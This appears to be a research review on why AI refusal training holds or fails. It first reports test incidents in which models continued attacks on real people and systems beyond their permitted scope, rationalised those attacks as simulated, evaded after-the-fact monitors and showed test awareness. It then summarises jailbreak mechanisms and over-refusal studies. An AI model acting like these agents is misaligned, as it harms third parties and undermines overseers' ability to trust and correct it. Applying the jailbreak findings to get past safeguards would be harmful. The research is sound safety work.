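The test conditions made the behaviour easier. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the cyber classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous operations in ordinary use. Some versions of the challenge were also faulty because the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

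With the filters off, only the model's own training could restrain it. The incident is therefore good evidence about how far that training generalises, but we can infer little from it about how often Anthropic's customers would see anything similar.

Anthropic's tests before release had given little warning. Anthropic had found Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of its earlier model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, an attack in which text is planted in a web page or file to redirect an agent. Resisting such attacks is a different skill from refraining from attacking others.

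### What the replays found

In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). During the run, it had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked them simply because it took them for part of the simulation.

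Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, agents often replace the full record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited it and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied all the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

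They replaced misleading words such as "personas" in every version. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it direct questions, including whether an attack would harm a real person.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, either preparing or attempting a further attack.

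The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. The summary already described the maintainer as real, so the drop probably came mostly from the ban. Explicitly prohibiting the attack had far more effect on Mythos 5 than telling it whom the attack would hurt. That is still a high failure rate for a plain instruction, though such instructions would normally come from a user or developer, not from the model's own summary.

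Other models had the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when questioned, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight at most in Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

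### Failing to recognise harm, or acting anyway

A model that fails to refuse when acting through tools may not recognise the harm while it is working, or it may recognise the harm and act anyway.

A correct answer to a direct question shows that the model can recognise the harm, but the question itself draws attention to the harm, and the model may not have recognised it during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In the others, the model may never have considered the harm, although written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches a decision.

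Simple ignorance does not explain the rest of the evidence well. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers' projects have one too. Another was that the challenge had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas innocent mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite one. Lack of ability does not explain this either, since Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

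Mythos 5's answers also became less accurate as the attack went on, and it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results from those 25 replays, it judged that they were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays and evidence for a link in one.

Anthropic found much the same in a separate incident, which it assessed in September. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, during a test that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely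 to see the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had dismissed such signs several times, reasoning that its plan would succeed either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which the model tends towards whatever conclusion would make it acceptable to finish the task. The model can recognise harm, on this account, but the task distorts its judgement. This account fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Complete indifference to harm would not explain why Mythos 5 stood down in Anthropic's replays when the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. But the evidence had to be very strong, and the 16 clarifications in AISI's replays were not enough.

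In a third incident that Anthropic examined, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most of Anthropic's replays.

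AISI's replays test whether a model will stop an attack better than they test whether it will start one, because they began when the attack was already under way and the summary included plans for continuing it. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but the attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Information about the maintainer might have mattered more if Mythos 5 had received it before making a plan.

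Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developer intends, may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training. Still, the replays give developers a reason not to infer how an agent will act from its answers about right and wrong.

The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

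### Results for newer models

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated challenges, each with a record of failed attempts at a permitted target. They ran each challenge two to five times per model. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

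| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

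GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it predicted the attack would be difficult, so it might do more harm if attacks were easier or it were more capable. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess because it correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond what its instructions allowed. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

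The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In an Anthropic challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The two newer models' rates were 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. In Anthropic's simulations they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do to a real target.

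Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement since Mythos 5, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested. The possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and far more often in the reasoning of the later Anthropic models.

This problem has grown with the latest release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without one for Opus 5.5 too, we can't tell whether its clean record in AISI's tests is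 due to better training, better detection of tests, or both.

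## Why does refusal hold in some cases and fail in others?

Mythos 5 could answer correctly that an attack would harm a real person and still continue it, so a model may recognise the harm even when it fails to refuse. Mismatched generalisation predicts that refusal will fail on inputs that safety training never covered, but it doesn't explain what the model learned from the inputs that training did cover. Researchers have offered several explanations, with most of the evidence coming from fairly small open-weight models because measuring what happens inside a model requires its weights.

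### Reacting to the wrong part of a request

Harmful requests in the training data usually contain a lot of harmless text. For example, a request for help faking a customer testimonial may begin with "Can you help me" and mention making a video. A single training example doesn't show the model which part of the request matters. Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to these harmless parts. If they are right, the model may also answer harmful requests that lack those parts, so over-refusal is evidence about what a model has learned.

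To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from harmful training requests and keep everything else. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They call these harmless versions refusal triggers. A version of Llama 3 8B distributed without its refusals refused 3.6% of the triggers. After supervised fine-tuning that gave refusals a weight of 0.2 in the loss and ordinary helpful answers 0.8, it refused 71.4%. As the triggers were reworded to be less like the originals, the rate fell to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%.

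A second result is harder to explain by shared features. When Xue and colleagues trained the model on the refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, it refused 95.8% of the school mathematics problems in a standard test, even though these have little in common with harmful requests. The model may have learned to answer whatever resembled Alpaca and refuse the rest. Replacing Alpaca with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers reduced this to 1.0%, probably because these examples closely resembled the harmful requests except that they were harmless. The new mixture also weakened refusal somewhat, with the model failing to refuse 8.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench instead of 1.4%.

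Training on refusals alone produces the same problem in other models. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) covers 30 combinations of six models and five types of harm, with about 700 training examples for each. After training, the models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts and 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones.

*Safety for Whom?* shows how easily a tester could mistake indiscriminate refusal for good generalisation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion, which raised its refusal rate from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general tests of harmful requests, most of which had nothing to do with politics, unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the 250 prompts in XSTest, which are safe but contain words or topics that suggest harm, up from 2% before the training.

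In a separate comparison, the researchers paired the harmful training prompts with harmless ones on the same subject but with a different purpose. On new pairs of this kind, the model refused 4.2% of the harmless prompts, down from 32.9%, and still refused 87.7% of the harmful ones, down from 91.9%. The model could evidently learn the distinction when its training examples required it, at least within one subject.

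Among released models, too, those that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on newly generated prompts. Its rankings of the models by safety on harmful prompts and by over-refusal on harmless ones had a correlation of 0.836, where 1 means identical order. Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99.3% of harmful prompts but answered only 67.8% of harmless ones. Llama 3.3 70B responded safely to 51.7% and answered 98.7%.

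Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training cannot separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but their figures include exceptions. Claude 4.5 responded safely to 93.2% of harmful prompts and answered 96.8% of harmless ones. For GPT-5, the rates were 96.9% and 92.8%. A correlation between models may also partly reflect how cautious each developer wanted its model to be.

The privacy test kept the information constant and changed only the task. It measured how often models repeated invented personal details from documents they were given. On average, they repeated the details 93.9% of the time when asked to paraphrase the document, compared with 14.9% when the request looked like a database query. GPT-5's rates were 93.4% and 0%. The form of the request clearly mattered, but the paraphrases may not have been failures, because a doctor who asks for a patient record in plainer words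 may well want the patient's name left in.

### A small change that misses some inputs

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights and activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, and the activations are the numbers the model computes from them as it processes a particular input.

In one study, researchers invented an artificial language so that they could define exactly which inputs were unsafe. Each input combined an operation with some material, like "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb" in English, and only the combination determined whether the input was safe. They taught small language models to follow instructions in this language, then trained them to respond to unsafe inputs with a fixed "null" token. For this safety training they used SFT, DPO or unlearning, and the unlearning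 method also penalised the unwanted answer.

The weights of any one layer after safety training are the old weights plus a change:

$$W_{\text{after}}=W_{\text{before}}+\Delta W$$

A layer multiplies its weights by the activations a that reach it, so after fine-tuning its output is W_before·a + ΔW·a. For safe inputs, ΔW·a was close to zero and the layer worked much as before. For unsafe inputs, ΔW·a was larger and moved their activations into a separate cluster. When Jain and colleagues increased ΔW beyond its trained size, the SFT model became more resistant to jailbreaks and kept its performance on safe inputs, which is good evidence that ΔW causes the refusals.

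They then built artificial versions of jailbreaks based on competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. In successful attacks, ΔW had little effect, and the activations resembled those of safe inputs. The resemblance was closer for stronger attacks. Against one DPO model, an attack that mixed safe and unsafe material succeeded 97.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for one that paired a safe operation with an unsafe one. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations for 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English also formed separate clusters.

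On this account, a jailbreak works because the model processes it as a safe request. However, Jain and colleagues measured the clusters from the end of the input onwards, and by then the model may already be more likely to answer than to refuse. The resemblance to safe inputs could partly result from that tendency to comply.

### The first words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied a model's output rather than its weights. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

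To measure this, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every position k in such an answer, they compared what the safety-trained model and its pretrained version would write next. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}p_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

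Here x is the request, y_{<k} is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two tokens are possible at each position. At the first position, the pretrained model gives a refusing token a probability of 10% and a complying token 90%, and training changes these to 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.99·log(9.9) + 0.01·log(0.011), or about 2.2. Further into the harmful answer, the pretrained model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, the tuned model gives them 88% and 12%, and the divergence is only about 0.002. This low value means that once a harmful answer has begun, the tuned model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

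Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with far higher divergence in the first few tokens than in later ones. They also tested whether the opening alone could make a model look safe, using pretrained versions of both models that had received no safety training. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had learned in pretraining how text tends to continue after an apology, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests just by making the apology likely.

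In the opposite test, where the answer already began with the first few tokens of a harmful response, the success rate of attacks on the safety-trained models rose from near zero to more than 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write SFT examples don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own answers, and once those reliably begin with a refusal, the model gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening. Their explanation also fits the success of repeated attempts, since one answer among many may happen to begin without a refusal.

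Two things complicate this account. The divergence compares a finished chat model with a pretrained one, so it includes changes in tone and format as well as safety. A cautious opening also doesn't always lead to a refusal. Safety on new harmful prompts in *SSP-Bench* fell from 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 85.5% for the 27-billion version. In responses to a separate set of attacks, Deniz and colleagues found that the larger model would give an ethical warning and then the harmful content in full.

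### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The first words of an answer depend on the request, so something in the model's activations must make a refusal likely before it writes anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple feature with this effect in 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They defined it as a difference of means:

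$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}a(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}a(x)$$

H is a set of 128 harmful requests and S a set of 128 harmless ones. The activations a(x) are a long list of numbers recorded at one layer and one token near the end of the prompt. Averaging over each set removes most of what is peculiar to each request, so the difference r between the two averages captures how harmful requests typically differ from harmless ones. Researchers call r the refusal direction because one can picture it as an arrow in the space of possible activations. Arditi and colleagues calculated r for many layers and tokens and kept the version with the strongest effect on refusal.

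Suppressing this feature made the models answer most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The feature therefore helps cause refusals.

What the feature represents is less clear. The requests in H are harmful and the model refuses them, so r could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a variant that compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, which ties the feature more closely to behaviour. Its main finding is that forcing the model to answer with a single letter suppresses refusal. This fits Qi and colleagues' account, because a one-letter answer leaves no room for the usual opening of a refusal.

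Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in a model's activations. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful request that the model would answer was grouped with the harmless ones. This supports the suspicion that Jain and colleagues' clusters partly reflect the decision to comply.

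To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests asking whether they could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A reader of the researchers' forum post, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply make refusing words more likely. This weakens part of the experiment, because "No" is such a word and the model might have produced it regardless of how it represented harm. The change to "Certainly" remains good evidence for a separate harmfulness direction.

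In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both directions to compare three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. They took measurements at the end of the request and over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

| Kind of request | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
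| Role play | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns. Role play suppressed the refusal but left the model's harmfulness signal intact. Hiding the request in code suppressed both, as Jain and colleagues would expect. In all three cases, the signal returned while the model was writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues think this came too late to change a response that had already begun, which is consistent with shallow alignment. Calling this signal knowledge of wrongdoing may be too strong, because Chua and colleagues derived it by comparing harmful and harmless text, so it may partly reflect the subject matter.

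When another model reworded the request, the tested model complied even though its refusal direction was active before it answered. An active refusal direction therefore does not guarantee a refusal.

Later work also suggests that the "single direction" account was too simple. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. But pushing activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, alongside others that affect the style of the refusal.

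### The training method matters too

Most of these studies examined finished models, so they could not show whether a different training method would have produced a different mechanism. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B using three methods: ordinary SFT; SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe; and ORPO, a form of preference tuning that, unlike DPO, needs no reference copy of the model.

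The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, which presents harmful requests plainly and in six disguised forms. The last column shows the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained only | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
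| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, pretrained only | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, pretrained only | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
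| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary SFT did worst overall because it left many jailbreaks working and produced the most over-refusal in every model. ORPO resisted attacks best but refused about a third of the safe prompts. Gemma trained with reasoning hardly over-refused, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked on it.

The training methods also had different effects inside the models. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each method in each model. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for SFT with reasoning. They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal most. These were either attention heads, which move information between tokens, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately.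 In Llama, the strongest component after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning it was an MLP that promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs.

Another of their experiments supports a distinction between recognising harm and carrying out a refusal. They strengthened the refusal direction in Qwen after SFT, which cut the attack success rate by up to 28.2 percentage points when they targeted the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, compared with 10.8 points when they targeted the layers with the strongest direct effect on refusal.

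Nguyen and colleagues connect these mechanisms to particular weaknesses. They found that Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role play and similar attacks after SFT, and attribute this to attention heads being sensitive to wording. Qwen relied on MLPs whatever the training method. It resisted those attacks better but remained weak against encoded requests. This pattern is only suggestive, since the study covered three models and used 60 requests for each form of attack. Qwen's pretrained version also gave harmful answers to far fewer StrongREJECT requests than the other two pretrained models, so some of its strengths may not come from safety training.

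The training data also differed between methods, which makes the comparison less reliable than the paper suggests. SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the researchers trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts built from the same safety data. Some of ORPO's advantage against jailbreaks may come from training on more safety examples. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the difference between the two kinds of SFT, because both used the same prompts.

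### Where the explanations conflict, and what they predict

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training in English sharply reduced harmful answers in 11 other languages, although the models' earlier safety training may have helped. Refusal therefore cannot depend only on particular words, and the models must also use something closer to meaning. But meaning cannot be the whole explanation, because putting a request into the past tense barely changes its meaning and often defeated refusal. A model may represent harm fairly generally and still have learned to refuse only when other familiar features are present.

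This would make over-refusal and the separate harmfulness direction compatible. Shallow alignment is also compatible with both if the refusal signal at the end of the prompt determines the first words of the response and the model has not been trained to stop later. The accounts do conflict over jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues' account requires the model to represent successful jailbreaks as safe, but Chua and colleagues found that role-play prompts were still represented as harmful. Each account probably applies to only some attacks.

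The explanations make different predictions about a kind of harmful request that nobody has tested.

| Explanation | The model will answer if | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal depends on incidental features | The request lacks features common in the training examples | The model refuses it and still answers harmless requests of the same form |
| A small weight change acts on unsafe inputs | Its activations resemble those of safe requests | Its activations look unsafe and the model answers anyway |
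| Training mainly changes the first words | The request makes a normal opening likely | The model begins a harmful answer and regularly stops itself |
| Harm and refusal have separate directions | The refusal signal is weak, even if the harm signal is strong | Weakening the refusal signal always weakens the harm signal |
| The training method shapes the mechanism | The request exploits a weakness of that method | Models trained by different methods fail on the same requests |

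A developer could use these predictions to choose a remedy. If a model recognises the harm in a new kind of request but does not refuse, training it on more examples of harmful subjects may help less than training it to refuse when it recognises harm. If it doesn't recognise the harm until it starts writing, letting it reason before answering might help. That would fit the finding that encoded requests worked on recent commercial models only with reasoning switched off. But reasoning isn't a reliable remedy, because it raised the share of harmful answers in the smallest Qwen3 model that Latif and colleagues tested.

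Zhao and colleagues also used the separate harmfulness signal to build a detector for requests that the model would wrongly answer. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that such a detector would do worse on requests hidden in code, at least until the model has begun its answer.

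## Which training methods make refusal hold more widely?

After refusal training, a model may have the knowledge it needs to refuse an unfamiliar attack but not reliably use it. Wang and colleagues, whose inequality for distribution shift appears above, tested this idea and based a training method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG) on it.

They started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and gave them ordinary refusal training. The small training set had 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The large set had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o wrote the answers in both. The familiar test used plain harmful requests like those in training. The four unfamiliar attacks were role-play prompts from the internet, requests put in the past tense, persuasion (which adds arguments for answering) and Self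 Cipher, which mentions a secret code but is written in plain language.

More examples of the same kind did little against the unfamiliar attacks. With the large set, the attack success rate against the 8B model fell from 7.5% to 3.5% on plain requests, but its average over the four attacks rose from 58% to 61%. For the 70B model, that average fell from 77% to 69%.

### What best-of-N sampling shows

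Wang and colleagues first tested each model with a single answer per request, built from the most probable token at each step. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers at random according to the model's own probabilities and keeps the best one, in this case the safest. An attack therefore succeeds only if all N answers are harmful, whereas one harmful answer is enough when counting an attacker's repeated tries.

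If q(x) is the chance that the model answers request x harmfully on one random try, the expected attack success rate is the average of q(x) to the power N over all the requests in X, the test set:

$$\text{ASR}_N=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}q(x)^N$$

With 64 answers per request, the 8B model's rate fell from 45.5% to 5.0% on role play and from 92.0% to 32.0% on persuasion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge to refuse these attacks, but that refusal training doesn't reliably get the model to use it.

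Under this formula, a model that answers harmfully 95% of the time has only about a 4% chance of doing so in all 64 tries, so a very weak tendency to refuse can produce an impressive result. Some of those refusals could also be random. Comparing how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapping would help to show whether it is recognising harm or refusing by chance.

### Reasoning before the answer

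To make the training data for SRG, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each harmful request with written guidelines that required it to reason in steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1 and base its final answer on the score. Two other models checked the results, and the researchers kept only responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then trained Llama to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone, without the guidelines. This technique, context distillation, teaches a model to act as if the guidelines were in its prompt.

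The table shows attack success rates after training on the large set.

| Attack | 8B, refusal training | 8B, refusal training, best of 64 | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusal training | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role play | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
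| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

SRG reduced the average success rate of the four unfamiliar attacks from 61% to 16% on the 8B model and from 69% to 15% on the 70B model. Extra data also helped more than it had with refusal training. On the 8B model, the success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 72% with the small training set to 44% with the large one, though 44% is still high.

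Training a model only to reason in steps did little to protect it against role play. With the small training set, Wang and colleagues found that role play succeeded 30.0% of the time after this training, compared with 31.5% after refusal training. Adding reflection and a safety score reduced this to 11.0%, and requiring the answer to be consistent with the score reduced it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, one model gave its own reasoning the lowest possible safety score and then wrote the harmful answer. Mythos 5 had a similar gap between judging an action harmful and refraining from it, but in Wang and colleagues' study a fairly simple change to the training data narrowed the gap.

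On coding, mathematics and tool use, the SRG models scored slightly higher on average than the refusal-trained ones. The 8B model averaged 51.4% with SRG and 49.1% with refusal training. These tests don't measure over-refusal, because they contain no harmless requests that look harmful. An SRG model also has to generate its reasoning before every answer, which takes more computing.

OpenAI had introduced a similar method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. It taught reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. OpenAI reported that the models resisted jailbreaks better, refused fewer harmless requests, and generalised better to unfamiliar inputs.

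### Reasons in place of stock refusals

A model can also learn from reasons included in the answer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a public safety dataset into a statement such as "I can't help with that" and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned pretrained models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only which parts of the refusals they included.

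In the table, the harmless prompts come from XSTest, and the harmful rate is an average over four tests that include jailbreaks.

| Training responses to harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B, harmless prompts answered | Mistral 7B, harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 25% | 56% | 27% |
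| Statement and rationale | 39% | 21% | 49% | 16% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Adding a rationale made the models safer, and removing the statement made them refuse fewer harmless prompts. Llama trained on both the statement and the rationale refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, but Llama trained on rationales alone gave instructions. Rationales that named the requested action worked even better, and Llama trained on these answered 80% of the harmless prompts.

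General ability barely declined, but the models became somewhat less safe on plain requests. In one set of malicious instructions, removing the statement raised the share that Llama answered from 2% to 6%, and the share that Mistral answered from 0% to 6%.

Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!" in front of each rationale. Llama then answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, although the phrase doesn't refuse anything. A fixed opening may be enough to teach a model to sort requests by superficial features. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different wordings raised the share of harmless prompts it answered from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for rationales alone.

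In another experiment, Kim and Kim added refusal statements only to training responses for requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless shooting questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. The effect was less specific than they suggest, because the share of harmless money questions it answered also fell, from 60% to 42%, even when the chosen word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot".

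### Training against attacks and varying the setting

Adversarial training finds attacks that work on a model during training and trains the model to behave safely under them. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attacks perturb the model's activations instead of rewriting its prompts. Representation rerouting (RR), a related method, redirects the activations that lead to harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues compared released LAT and RR versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with their own SRG version of the same model. Persuasion attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the original model, 26% against SRG, 4% against RR and 2% against LAT. When requests were rephrased in the past tense, SRG reduced the success rate from 21% to 6%, and RR and LAT both reduced it to 2%. LAT and RR, which act on activations, did better than SRG, which relies on reasoning, on the attacks that were hardest to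 stop. However, the methods used different training data, and the comparison doesn't show how much this robustness increased over-refusal.

Developers can instead add examples of known attacks to the safety training data. Doing this stopped GPT-3.5 Turbo from answering harmful requests reworded in the past tense, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Training examples can vary in setting as well as wording. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for Claude 4 used chats without tools. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to reinforcement learning exercises of this kind, but left the users' requests unchanged. Claude never needed the tools, yet it improved faster on tests of harmful behaviour by agents than it did with the original exercises.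 The summary describes the reduction in harmful behaviour as substantial, while the detailed results describe a small but significant improvement.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes adding new types of decision from placing decisions in new contexts. The tool descriptions changed only the context, but they were easy to add, so even a small improvement may be worthwhile.

### The safety tax

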